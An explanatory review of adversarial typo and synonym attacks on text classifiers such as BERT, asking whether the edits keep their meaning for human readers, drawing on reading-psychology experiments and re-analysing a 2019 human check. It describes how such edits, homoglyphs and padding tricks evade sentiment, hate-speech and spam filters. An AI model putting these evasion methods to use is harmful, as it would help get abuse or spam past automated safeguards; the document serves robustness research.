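# Do adversarial typos and word swaps keep their meaning for human readers?

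## What an adversarial text edit is and what it means to keep the meaning

An adversarial text edit is a change to a text, often a very small one, that makes a computer model give a wrong answer about it. The model may be a spam filter, a program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or a general language model answering an exam question. Researchers make such edits to look for weaknesses, and spammers make them to get their mail delivered. An edit exposes a weakness only if the old answer is still right for the new text. If the edit has changed what the text says, a model that changes its answer may be correct.

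A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier for film reviews, for example, labels each review positive or negative, and should label the line "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" positive. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives two small edits to this line that each change the classifier's answer to negative: respelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" and dropping the "o" from "downbeat". An attack is a procedure for finding such edits. The paper's attack tries every permitted one-letter change to the sentence until one flips the answer. For a two-letter attack, the program keeps the single change that left the classifier least confident, then tries every permitted change to the remaining words.

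### The condition that the attack cannot check

The true label of a text is the answer that competent readers would give for it. Theorists write it as O(x), where O stands for an "oracle", an imagined authority that always returns the true label of a text x. The model's own answer is f(x). Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, start from a text that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), and count an edited version x′ as an adversarial example of the usual kind if three things hold:

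1. x′ is one of the edits that the rules allow the attacker to make;
2. f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model's answer has changed;
3. O(x′) = O(x), so the true label has not.

A program can verify the first two conditions in a fraction of a second. It has no way to look up the third. Somebody labelled the original review when the dataset was built, but nobody has labelled x′, which did not exist until the attack produced it. The usual practice is to copy the old label across. Pruthi and colleagues measure the robustness of a classifier C as the average, over sentences s, of

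min over permitted edits s′ of 1[C(s′) = y]

where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier's answer equals y and 0 if it does not. The y in this formula is the true label of s, the unedited sentence. They state the assumption behind it openly: in sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, edits of one or two characters do not change the label. That is plausible for "beuatiful". It is less safe as a general rule, since dropping one inner letter turns "friend" into "fiend".

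An edit can also leave a text that people cannot label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, let their oracle assign such inputs to a "garbage class". A review that an edit has made incoherent fails the third condition, just as one changed from positive to negative does.

Asking people about every edit is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so attacks rely on proxy measures. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a software library with 16 published attacks and breaks each of them into four components. A transformation proposes edits, a search method decides which proposals to try, and a goal function checks whether the model's answer has flipped. The fourth component is a set of constraints, which take the place of a human reader by rejecting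 proposals that seem to change the text too much, for example because they alter too many letters or score too low on an automatic measure of similarity. For a long time, many attacks did this check badly or not at all. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, says that an edit must leave the "should-be" output unchanged and finds that few of the works it reviews had considered this.

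There is a theoretical reason to expect errors from any such proxy. A perfect measure of distance between texts would place every text with the same true label as x closer to x than any text with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With the measure and a few labelled examples of each class, a classifier could give every new text the label of its nearest example and never make an error. A constraint that always correctly identified whether an edit had kept the label could therefore be used to build a better classifier than the one under attack. Real constraints are approximations, and only human readers can establish how good they are.

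### Kinds of edit, and why text differs from images

Character-level edits change letters inside words. Pruthi and colleagues allow four: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, and replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, they don't change the first or last letter of a word, very common words, or words shorter than four letters. Homoglyph edits are a special case that replaces an ordinary character with a lookalike from elsewhere in the computer's character set. Word-level edits replace, insert or remove whole words, and most try to use synonyms. An attacker can also add text without changing the original, for instance by adding a few friendly words to the end of an abusive message.

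*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) divides text attacks into those meant to look like the original, such as typos and lookalikes, and those meant to keep its meaning, such as synonym swaps. A typo may make a word unreadable, whereas a bad synonym is readable but has a different meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans give the example of "the whole race of human kind", where "competition" could be found in a thesaurus as a synonym for "race" but doesn't fit the phrase.

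Adversarial examples became popular through work on images, where the third condition seemed easy to meet. An image attack typically shifts each pixel by a tiny amount, such as at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers set such limits because the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a cat with a dog "is not an interesting attack". The limit on pixel changes served as a proxy for visual similarity, since a viewer who cannot see any difference between two pictures will give them the same label.

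Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart in text, because two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable. Some lookalike symbols come close, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", which have the same shape in most fonts. Others are easier to tell apart, and one of the lookalikes for the digit 7 in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) is plainly a different shape. Anyone who compares the two versions of a text side by side will spot an ordinary typo or word swap. A small edit can also change the meaning a lot, as in "The film is now worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing", which differ by one letter.

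The problem arises only when the text has a right answer to preserve. Much recent work on language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful material. As Rando and colleagues observe, the defender's aim there is to prevent harmful output whatever the input, so an attacker may write anything and there is no original label to keep. The third condition does apply in full to a misspelt review or a reworded exam question.

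### Four properties that come apart

People often say that an edit "preserves the meaning" when they have tested something narrower or different. Label preservation, which some papers call validity, requires only that the edited text keep its true label, while meaning preservation requires that it say the same thing. An edit that preserves the meaning normally preserves the label too, but in a two-label task, preserving the label is much easier. For example, if an edit changes a review's praise for the acting to praise for the costumes, the meaning changes but the label is still positive.

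Chen, Ji and Evans give a sharper example from natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" changes the first sentence's meaning by reversing the description of the weather, but the label stays the same because the conclusion still follows from the second half of the sentence.

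More rarely, an edit does the opposite and changes the correct answer while keeping the meaning. Morris and colleagues found an example in the task of deciding whether a passage is in Modern English or the Early Modern English of Shakespeare's day, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can have this effect. No similarity score for meaning, however good, would catch the error, because the label depends on the wording.

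Intelligibility is whether readers can work out what the edited text says. It is separate from the label, because readers can often guess a label from fragments. Someone who couldn't understand "beuatiful" would still call that review positive because of "triumph". Correct labels are therefore weak evidence that readers understood every word. Legibility is narrower and concerns whether readers can make out a single word or character. A text can be fully legible and still be hard to understand, as some edits by TextFooler are. This widely used attack swaps words for supposed synonyms until the classifier errs. In one example that Morris and colleagues collected, a review said that three film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and TextFooler changed what they deliver to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Each word is in the dictionary, but "baffling" is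 no longer praise and "sappy motorbike" has no clear meaning.

An edit is natural if readers do not suspect that a machine altered the text. Another TextFooler edit changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which still sounds like praise of a sort, though hardly anyone would write it. Readers can also notice an edit without finding it suspicious. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) shows two edits of the same review, which originally begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A typo attack changes "graced" to "gaced", while TextFooler produces "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". A reader may put "gaced" down to careless typing, but that would not explain the TextFooler version.

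Morris and colleagues combine several of these demands in one framework. In it, an attack needs a goal, such as producing a wrong label, and a set of constraints that the edited text must satisfy. They group the constraints under four headings and illustrate each with an edit of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it.

| Constraint | An edit that breaks it | What goes wrong |
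|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The line has a different meaning |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The edit adds a grammatical error |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ from the original |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | "Gonna" is centuries too late, so a reader may suspect tampering |

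The "winter's day" line is fluent and only one word away from the original, so it would pass any test of grammar and most tests of overlap. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and fails only on style. In the scheme used by Morris and colleagues, semantics corresponds to meaning preservation, and non-suspicion to naturalness. Label preservation has no separate heading because they treat it as a consequence of keeping the semantics, though they acknowledge "wherefore" as an exception. They treat intelligibility as a premise, writing that misspellings preserve semantics as long as human readers can correct them. Experiments are needed to test whether readers can do so, and whether synonym attacks keep the meaning. On average, the readers in their own study did not agree that synonym attacks do.

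### What a changed label does to the score

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an edit that makes the model err. Suppose a classifier labels 900 reviews correctly and an attack flips its answer on 450 of them, a success rate of 50%. If human readers find that the edits also changed the true label in 10% of those 450 reviews, or 45, only 405 are model errors and the success rate falls to 45%. With only two labels, the model's new answers on the other 45 are correct because they changed along with the sentiment, but the original scoring counts them as errors.

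In general, the rate to report is s × p, where s is the raw success rate and p is the share of successful edits that keep the label. This correction can change which of two attacks ranks higher. An attack with a raw rate of 60% that keeps the label in 60% of its successful edits has a corrected rate of 36%, which is lower than the 40.5% for an attack with a raw rate of 45% that keeps the label in 90% of them. The corrected rate counts only demonstrated errors, and the model may have others. The attack stopped on those 45 reviews as soon as the model's answer changed, and a longer search might have found an edit that changed the answer and kept the label.

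An attack tries many candidate edits and keeps one that changes the model's answer. If the classifier is reasonably good, changing what the text says is one reliable way to do that. Successful edits are therefore likely to include more broken labels than a random sample of typos or synonyms would, so p has to be measured on the successful edits. Readers also disagree with a dataset's labels when the text is unedited. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), participants gave the official label to about 89% of the original reviews. A 10% rate of "changed" labels could be ordinary disagreement, so a study needs an original-text control, in which the same kind of readers label unedited texts.

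### What different attackers need

To show that a model has made an error, an edit only has to preserve the label. Whether the edit would be useful to someone depends on who that person is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by the limits they work under. Some must preserve the content of a given item, some may create any item that carries a certain payload or looks genuine, and some face no limits. Research on small perturbations had mostly assumed the strictest limit, that nobody can tell the altered item from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to meet this limit and could not find a compelling one.

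Their clearest example of a tolerant audience is the viewers of a pay-per-view boxing match that a pirate streams past an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will accept cropping or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, in which readers of an illegally shared PDF know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as the meaning survives. Such edits must keep the text intelligible and preserve its meaning, but they don't have to look natural.

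Hate speech is similar in one respect, since its writer wants readers to understand the insult and doesn't need to hide the edits. For this reason, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that research had its priorities wrong. They put fooling the detector, keeping the hostile meaning and saving effort ahead of small changes and fluent prose. Real abusers, in their account, put a space inside a word ("foo lish") or add "peace peace peace" at the end. A published synonym attack, given an offensive sentence about a toaster, changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and lost most of the offence, so the edit may well evade the filter but no longer delivers the insult.

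A spammer has no original text to preserve. Any message will do if it delivers the advertisement, so strict meaning preservation doesn't matter as long as readers can understand what is being advertised. Chen, Gao and colleagues concede, though, that spam and fake news get more of the response their authors want when they look natural. The case for naturalness is stronger for phishing, because standard security advice is to look for errors and clumsy writing. Dyrmishi and colleagues accordingly ask for both validity and naturalness wherever a text has to influence a human reader. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chen, Gao and colleagues have in mind a reader who only needs to understand the message, while Dyrmishi and colleagues have in mind one who must also believe it.

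A student who rewrites a stolen paper to get past a plagiarism checker must keep the argument and the grammar, and the result must look like honest work. What counts as suspicious depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues remark that a sentence may pass in a kindergartner's homework but stand out in an academic paper. Teachers can be attackers too. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes exam questions with lookalike symbols that are meant to trip up chatbots. The symbols must be easy for people to read, and the chatbots must not recognise them. The method still works if a student notices that a 7 looks odd, as long as the student reads it as a 7.

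## What reading experiments show about misspelled words

The assumption that a typo leaves a review readable comes from the psychology of reading. Pruthi and colleagues don't allow an attack to change the first or last letter of a word. For this rule they cite Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis and a 2003 web page by the psychologist Matt Davis. They say these studies showed that people can understand text with jumbled inner letters as long as the outer letters stay in place. The thesis and the web page support this claim less strongly than Pruthi and colleagues suggest. Later experiments give better evidence, but mostly for swapped letters, which are only one of the four kinds of edit that the attack makes.

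### The "Cambridge" paragraph

A paragraph of scrambled English circulated online in September 2003. Its anonymous author credited Cambridge University with finding that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", as long as the first and last letters are in the right place. Davis worked at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, where a large group studies language, but he had not heard of any such research. He published a line-by-line analysis of the paragraph and later learned that the idea went back to Rawlinson, at Nottingham University.

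Rawlinson described his work in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*. He wrote that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors in a page of muddled text. His 1976 thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, covers some 16 experiments on adults and children, or about 36 counting variants. In one, he kept the first two and last two letters of each word and either shuffled the letters between them or replaced them with x's. If readers needed only the ends of a word and its length, the x's would work as well as the shuffled letters. He concluded that readers do use the middle letters but identify them largely without regard to their position. His summary of the thesis gives conclusions but no scores, and reviewers rejected the papers in which he tried to publish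 the main findings.

Davis's page is largely a criticism of the claim that attack papers cite it for. He calls the idea that only the first and last letters matter "clearly wrong", and demonstrates this by scrambling three news headlines by the paragraph's rule. One begins "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", and many readers will need to be told that "magltheuansr" is "manslaughter". The original paragraph is easier to read for several reasons. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words are intact, most of them short grammatical words that show how the sentence fits together. The scrambled words mostly have neighbouring letters swapped ("porbelm", not "pborlem") and keep roughly their original sound, and none of them spells another word.

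Davis agrees with the paragraph on one point, citing McCusker, Gough and Bias (1981) in connection with experiments that flash a word on a screen very briefly. People detect the outer letters more easily than the middle ones, and when they get the position of a middle letter wrong, they tend to swap it with another. This gives an attacker a reason to leave the outer letters alone, but it does not show that changing the inner ones is harmless.

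### What a misspelling costs the reader

A reader's eyes rest on a word for about a quarter of a second, then jump to another, and sometimes jump back. Psychologists call these stops fixations. Eye trackers record them, and more or longer fixations are a sign of difficulty.

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the Cambridge claim by tracking the eye movements of 30 University of Durham students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered versions, the experimenters swapped two letters in every content word of five letters or more, about 40% of all the words. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside the word slowed them to 227 words a minute (11% slower), swaps at the end to 189 (26%) and swaps at the beginning to 163 (36%).

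Replacing letters slows reading much more than reordering them does. Rayner and colleagues compare their results with those of Rayner and Kaiser (1975), who substituted wrong letters in a similar way. The table gives reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text.

| Edit | At the beginning | Inside the word | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped (2006) | 1.6 (rpoblem) | 1.1 (probelm) | 1.3 (problme) |
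| Similar-looking letters substituted (1975) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 2 (pncblem) | 2 (problnc) |
| Dissimilar letters substituted (1975) | 4 (fyoblem) | 3 (prkylem) | 3 (problky) |

The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between swaps and substitutions is large. Substitutions also reduced comprehension, except when the new letters were inside the word and looked like the old ones. This matters for attacks because hitting a neighbouring key substitutes a letter that often looks nothing like the original. An attacker who changes one letter in one word disrupts the text far less than Rayner and Kaiser did, but that change is still a substitution, so the evidence on swaps doesn't cover it.

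People can read more slowly and still understand just as well. The Durham students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. Readers can evidently do well on comprehension questions without working out every word.

Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, tested more directly whether readers understood individual words. Twenty young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over read similar sentences, again with letters swapped at the beginning, inside or at the end of the longer words. They answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the swaps did not affect their scores. They then reread the sentences and circled every word they did not understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled none of the altered words and nobody circled more than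 two, but they circled about nine in ten of the random strings, such as "eoynam", that the experimenters had mixed in. Each reader had seen roughly 250 altered words, so on these figures the readers failed to recover at most about 0.2% of them.

That is a very low rate, though the conditions favoured the readers. The instructions warned them that some letters might be mixed up, and they had already read every sentence once before they did the circling. The experimenters had also left out the hardest swaps, those that produce another real word or cross the boundary between two parts of a word. Swaps across that boundary make a word harder to identify. Rayner and colleagues note, for example, that "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine".

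The best evidence on misspellings that people really make comes from *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (Hahn, Bisk and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took these misspellings from a collection of corrected writing. More than a third were phonetic, and the others included dropped letters (16.7%), wrong keys (10.5%) and added letters (8.3%), so the mix overlaps with every type of edit that Pruthi and colleagues allow. Sixteen native speakers read 20 newspaper articles in which either 10% or 50% of the words contained an error. Some versions had the real misspellings and others had swapped letters. After each article, the reader chose one of four names to complete a statement about it.

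The readers chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 70% in an earlier experiment with error-free versions of the same articles. So even very heavy damage seems to leave the gist of an article intact. The comparison is rough because 320 answers give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and a reader can pick the right name without understanding every adjective. When the readers first looked at a misspelled word, they spent about 24 milliseconds longer on it than on a correct one. When half the words contained errors, they spent about 7 milliseconds longer on every word, including the correct ones. They also stopped on more words in texts with swaps than in texts with real misspellings.

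### How readers recover the word

Psychologists use masked priming to study the first moments of word recognition. In *A behavioral database for masked form priming*, Adelman, Johnson and colleagues ran such an experiment with over 1,000 people at 14 sites. On each trial, participants saw a row of hash signs for half a second, then a string of lowercase letters, the prime, for 50 milliseconds. A string of capitals replaced the prime, and participants pressed a button to indicate whether the capitals spelled a real word. The instructions did not mention the prime, but people respond faster when it resembles the word, so researchers can use response times to infer which misspellings the reading system treats as close to the word.

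*A backwards glance at words* recounts that people recognise JUDGE faster after "jugde" than after "jupte". Both primes, the strings shown before JUDGE, have wrong letters in the same two positions, so they would help equally little if readers checked a word position by position. *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable* reports response times from a related task, in which people judge whether two strings match. They took about 500 milliseconds when the prime was the word itself, 504 when it had two letters swapped and 525 when it had two letters replaced. Readers evidently register which letters a word contains more firmly than they register the order.

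Davis and his colleague Dennis Norris explain this in a later version of the web page, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*. In their account, the brain gathers noisy evidence about a word and stops as soon as it has enough. A reader who can't yet tell whether the letters spell "read" or "raed" doesn't need to look longer, because only "read" is a word. They concede that not all reading researchers accept this explanation. However, a computer model that Norris helped to build on this principle reads the Cambridge paragraph correctly and also detects that "raed" is not a proper word.

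Outer letters matter more partly because they are easier to see. Inner letters have neighbours crowding them on both sides, while the first and last letters each have a space on one side. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Eisler, who filled the spaces between words with hash signs. The last letter then lost its advantage over the inner letters, but the first letter did not, probably because it narrows down the words the reader has to consider.

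Context also helps people read misspelled words. Hahn and colleagues explain their results using a language model they trained to predict text one character at a time. A swap often creates a letter pair that is rare in English, such as the "tn" in "innocetn", whereas dropping a letter to make "inocent" leaves a word that looks like ordinary English. Errors in the surrounding words make the next word harder to predict, which would explain why people read correct words more slowly. But Rayner and colleagues point out that if readers relied on context alone, substituted letters would not be so much harder to read than swapped ones.

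This account also implies that readers should sometimes fail to recover the intended word. A reader who sees "slat" has no reason to look for "salt", because "slat" is already a word. Other scrambled strings are equally close to several words. Davis reproduces a reader's example, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or shapers with points and pleats. Warrington and colleagues excluded such cases from their experiment. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits turn one word into another, which their rules allow.

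### Differences between languages and readers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed Hebrew-English bilinguals sentences in both languages and asked them to reproduce what they had read. The words appeared one at a time in quick succession, so readers could not look back. Swapped letters had little effect in English, but in Hebrew performance on the altered words "deteriorated dramatically".

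Velan and Frost attribute the difference to how the two languages organise their vocabulary. Most Hebrew words are built on a root, usually of three consonants, and many roots share the same consonants in a different order, so a swap often points to another family of words. Velan and Frost's further study, *Letter-transposition effects are not universal*, found that a prime with its root letters swapped slowed people's responses to Hebrew words. Hebrew readers still seem to see letters the same way English readers do. Kinoshita, Norris and Siegelman's *Transposed-letter priming effect in Hebrew in the same-different task* found that when people only had to judge whether two strings matched, swapped letters gave the same benefit as in English, whatever the structure of the word. Boudelaa's *Letter Transposition Effects in Arabic English Bilinguals* describes a similar split in Arabic, where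 the benefit appears in matching tasks but not in tasks that require people to look a word up in memory. We therefore can't assume from English results that readers will still understand Hebrew or Arabic text after an attack swaps its letters.

In *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) tested 100 students and staff at a British university who read English. Readers approaching the word "monkey" had "mnokey" or "mrekey" in the corner of the eye, and the correct spelling replaced it when their eyes crossed an invisible boundary on the screen to reach the word. Swapped letters disrupted reading less than replaced ones, and the size of the difference hardly varied with spelling, vocabulary or other skills, at least within the normal adult range.

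Swapped letters disrupt readers with dyslexia more than other readers. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2022) used the same method in *Parafoveal processing and transposed‐letter effects in dyslexic reading* to compare 25 students with dyslexia and 26 without. Before the students looked directly at a word, its first two letters were either swapped, so that "nearly" became "enarly", or replaced, so that it became "acarly". Students without dyslexia then looked at the word for 253 milliseconds on average after a correct preview, 261 after a swap and 286 after a substitution. Students with dyslexia took 298, 337 and 340, so a swap disrupted them almost as much as wrong letters did. This is evidence that the first stage of reading is less flexible in people with dyslexia. Both groups understood the text equally well, but every word was correctly spelled by the time they looked at it directly,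 so the experiment does not show how well people with dyslexia understand a text full of typos.

Age had a smaller effect. In the study by Warrington and colleagues, swaps at the beginning of words slowed older readers more than young ones, but both groups' comprehension was equally good. There is less evidence about second-language readers, because Hahn, Warrington, Kirkby, Lee and their colleagues all recruited only native English speakers. Velan and Frost did test bilinguals, who coped with swapped letters in English. But a reader who doesn't know the word "downbeat" is unlikely to recover it from "dwnbeat".

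### From reading experiments to attacks

The experiments gave readers more errors to deal with than the attacks do. Readers coped with errors in 40% or even half of the words, whereas Pruthi and colleagues change one or two letters in a sentence. Skilled native readers with enough time should nearly always recover a longish English word when two adjacent inner letters are swapped, unless the swap produces another word. The study by Hahn and colleagues suggests that readers still get the gist when letters are dropped, added or mistyped, but it does not separate those errors from other kinds.

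The experimenters also chose their words by length or at random, without considering what each word contributed to the meaning. An attacker wants the word that matters most to the classifier, which in a film review is often the word that carries the opinion. Such words can be hard to guess from context. If a reader cannot make out the word after "The acting is", they cannot tell whether it was praise. Most of the questions in these experiments were not about such words, so a reader could miss an adjective or two and still answer correctly.

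A low average rate of misreading is also less reassuring when an attack can search for the edits that do mislead readers. A seven-letter word has well over a hundred possible one-letter edits under the rules of Pruthi and colleagues, most of them added letters, so a sentence with ten such words has more than a thousand. If only 0.2% of those edits misled human readers, the attack would still have a few to choose from.

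How often an attack produces a misleading typo depends on the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues report that their edits more often turn a word into a string that a word-based model does not recognise. Such a model discards "beuatiful" as unknown, while a person reads it with barely a pause. Harmless typos can therefore fool this kind of classifier, and an attack seldom needs a misleading one. Reading experiments cannot show how often each kind occurs in attacks, because their misspellings were chosen without a classifier. To find out, researchers have to show people the edits that fooled a model and ask them whether the review is positive or negative.

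## The 2019 check of typos that fooled a sentiment classifier

Pruthi and colleagues checked whether 50 film reviews kept their original sentiment for human readers after a typo attack had made a classifier confuse positive with negative. 48 of them did. The paper is mainly about a defence against such typos and describes the check in two sentences.

### How the attack finds a typo

The reviews are single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film reviews labelled for sentiment. The main target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Pruthi and colleagues trained it further to label reviews as positive or negative. BERT was among the best models of its day, but it is now old and very small, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

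Each edit swaps two letters, drops one, adds one or replaces one with a neighbouring key on the keyboard, always inside a word of at least four letters. The attack skips stopwords, very common words such as "with". Pruthi and colleagues take their stopword list from NLTK, a widely used language-processing library.

In "beautiful", these rules keep the "b" and the "l" in place and leave seven inner letters to change. The attack can swap any of six neighbouring pairs (giving "beuatiful", for example), drop any inner letter, replace one with any of about four nearby keys, or add any letter of the alphabet in any of eight gaps. That makes roughly 250 misspellings, about 200 of them additions.

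The program tries such misspellings for every eligible word. When it needs a second edit, it builds only on the most damaging first one, which skips most of the possible pairs. An average review has about 5 million versions with typos in at most two words, according to *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020). A full search could find more errors, so the two-edit scores below may overstate the model's robustness. Without an attack, BERT labelled 90.3% of the reviews correctly.

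| Edits the attack could use | BERT's accuracy after one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Drops only | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Neighbouring keys only | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Additions only | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% | 24.6% |

These are worst-case scores. An accuracy of 45.8% means that for 54.2% of the reviews, either BERT was wrong about the original text or at least one of the many possible typos made it wrong. A random typo would lower accuracy much less.

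A simpler model that looks up whole words started lower, at 79.2%, but fell only to 58.6% after one edit. Such a model treats nearly all the misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so trying more of them doesn't help the attacker. BERT breaks an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that it knows. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), it splits "inspird" into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which relates to inspiration. Each misspelling can produce a different set of pieces, and the attacker needs only one set that misleads the model.

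### The human check

Pruthi and colleagues used 50 reviews that the attack had altered and the classifier then misclassified, with 50 unchanged reviews as a control. The perceived sentiment matched the original label in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unchanged ones. They reported this result under the heading "Human Intelligibility", but they measured label preservation.

The paper does not report how many people read the reviews, what instructions they had or how often they agreed with one another. It also does not break the results down by type or number of edits, identify the classifier that the 50 reviews had fooled, or describe the two reviews that failed. The guide to the published code explains how to run the attacks and the defence but does not mention the human check.

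The missing instructions matter because readers can be asked in several ways whether a review has "preserved" its sentiment. Readers who see the original beside the edited version, or who know the official label, will find it easier to agree than readers who label the edited review without help. The score on the unchanged reviews is weak evidence that the task was easy. If readers matched the labels 89% of the time, the agreement Dyrmishi and colleagues found on unedited texts, they would match 49 or more out of 50 only about 2% of the time. But the two studies used different readers and texts, so the 2019 reviews may just have been clearer.

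A breakdown by type of edit would also have helped, because some types disturb readers more than others. An added letter leaves the original letters in order, whereas a wrong key replaces one of them. Additions alone lowered BERT's accuracy almost as much as all four types together, so they may have made up most of the 50 reviews. Even with a breakdown, the groups would have been small. If 12 of the 50 typos were wrong keys and readers judged all 12 reviews correctly, their true accuracy on wrong-key typos could still be as low as 76%.

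### How much 50 reviews can show

Another 50 reviews would probably have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a proportion p observed in n cases, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 100%, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The results are as follows.

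| Reviews | Sentiment kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and misclassified | 48 of 50 (96%) | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Unchanged | 49 of 50 (98%) | 89.5% to 99.6% |

The effect of the typos alone is the difference between the two rates. The observed difference is one review, or 2 percentage points. Combining the two intervals with Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a range from no loss to a loss of about 12 points.

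The check is precise enough to support the paper's main claim. One edit cut BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points, from 90.3% to 45.8%. If the sentiment survived in 96% of the misclassified reviews, about 43 of those points were real errors by the model. Even at the bottom of the interval, 86.5%, the figure would be about 38 points, so edits that changed a review's sentiment would explain only a small part of the drop.

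The check is too small to distinguish an attack that preserves the sentiment in 96% of reviews from one that preserves it in 90%, or to rank the four types of edit. An attack that changed the sentiment in one review out of ten would still preserve it in at least 48 of 50 reviews about one time in nine.

These intervals also assume that the 50 reviews were a random sample of the misclassified ones, and they allow only for chance. Differences in method can have a larger effect. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the same attack against newer classifiers and paid five online workers to rate each altered text from 1 to 5. By their count, 61% of the texts from the Stanford collection kept their label, as did 50% of a set of longer film reviews. But they counted a label as lost whenever the median rating was neutral, so some texts would have failed even without typos. We can't tell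 how many, because the workers rated no unedited texts. Their figures are a reason to doubt that 96% would hold under every method of asking, but they don't measure how much harm the typos did.

### Typos that spell another word

Pruthi and colleagues assumed that editing one or two characters leaves the correct answer unchanged. *HotFlip* (2017), an earlier attack paper, had argued that readers can probably still infer a text's meaning after a few character changes, but that word changes need extra safeguards. The 2019 check covered only sentiment, although the attack also cut BERT's accuracy at detecting paraphrases from 89% to 31% with two edits.

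The assumption does not always hold. The attack can turn "friend" into "fiend" or swap two letters of "sacred" to make "scared". Some permitted edits, such as "immortal" to "immoral" or "gripping" to "griping", would matter a good deal in a film review. The rules block the change from "now" to "not" because those words have only three letters and differ in the last one. But neither the rules nor the version of the attack in the TextAttack library includes a check that the result is a misspelling.

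The attack does sometimes produce real words. In one abusive comment that Asthana and colleagues attacked, it changed the "t" in a slur about mental disability to the "g" below it on the keyboard, which made "regarded". The classifier then labeled the comment harmless. The rest of the comment was still plainly abusive, so the typo removed an insult without changing the true label.

Few of the possible edits turn a word into another real word. For *CLEARPOND*, a database of similar words, Marian, Bartolotti and colleagues (2012) took 27,751 common English words and counted how many of the others differed from each by one added, dropped or replaced letter. The average word had 2.83 such neighbours, and about 36% had none. The 2019 rules permit nearly 200 misspellings of a seven-letter word, which is about the average length in the *CLEARPOND* list. Even if the rules allowed every neighbour,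 only about 1.5% of those misspellings would be real words.

The rules exclude many of a word's neighbours. Marian and colleagues list "planet", "plan" and "plank" as neighbours of "plant", but only "planet" keeps the last letter, as the rules require. A replacement letter must also come from a nearby key. Their count omits swaps of adjacent letters, such as "sacred" and "scared", but a seven-letter word has only four pairs of adjacent inner letters to swap.

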